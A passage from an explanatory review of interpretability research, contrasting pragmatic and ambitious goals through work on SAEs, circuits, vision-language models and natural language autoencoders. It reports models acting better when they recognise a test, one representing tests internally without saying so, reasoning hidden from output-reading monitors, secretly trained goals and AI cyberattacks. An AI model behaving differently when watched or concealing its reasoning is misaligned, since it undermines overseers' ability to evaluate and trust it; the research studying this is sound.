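### The case for judging by use

Some of the researchers who developed these methods now think the field should stop treating complete explanation as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind changed direction. They recommend choosing a real problem, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

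Their main evidence is their own work on SAEs. They spent months improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active features, but this taught them little about what SAEs were good for. They learned more by trying specific tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same change of direction, Nanda says that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses about an unfamiliar behaviour, but that simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

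In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations during the tests. This raised the rate to about 8%. The researchers didn't need a circuit to do this, and SAEs did no better than this single direction.

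The argument also applies to circuits in VLMs. Faithfulness and circuit size are the same kind of measure as reconstruction error, and nobody knows how much more useful a circuit is with a faithfulness of 0.90 than with 0.80. On the pragmatic view, someone who wants to detect hallucinations should first try the model's own answer probabilities and trace circuits only if doing so improves detection.

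Understanding can still be the aim. Nanda and colleagues accept any task that tests a falsifiable prediction, such as an experiment in which researchers had to discover a goal that others had secretly trained into a model. They also warn that a stand-in task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" would do well on a test made of such cases but miss real deception.

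Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to aim at fully understanding models by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output. Another is the need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems.

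One of the team's newer methods, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), does not use circuits. It trains one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The descriptions are much easier to read than a graph of 1,000 features. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

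### What a partial explanation can miss

Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares a fix that nobody understands to changing settings in broken software until it runs. The fix may stop working without warning, and nobody will know which changes to the model might break it. An explanation of why it works is more likely to carry over to future models, or at least to show when it will fail.

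Experiments on VLMs give this argument some support. Kim and colleagues found that one set of heads can be enough to name an object even when other heads can do much of the same work. Such a set may be adequate for predicting the model's answers to ordinary photographs, but if an engineer switched it off to remove an ability, the other heads might preserve it. A monitor that reads only the first set could also fail if the model came to rely on the other heads. Zhou found a different risk with SAE features, where two sets that each improved a VLM's reasoning made it worse when combined.

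Work without an immediate application can also become useful later. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several cases, including the discovery of register tokens, which led to better vision transformers. Register tokens are extra tokens where the network can store general information instead of using image patches.

However, full understanding may not be possible. A commenter on Gao's post objects that a model contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out a hidden mechanism anywhere else in the model, which self-repair makes difficult in practice. The commenter adds that if researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable, it is unclear how the ambitious approach still differs from the pragmatic one.

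*I Can See Everything* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a claim by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that most neurons in large language models have one main function. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B is about 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Mowshowitz considers this an important advance but doubts that it means interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing each neuron's function would make circuits easier to understand, but researchers would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer.
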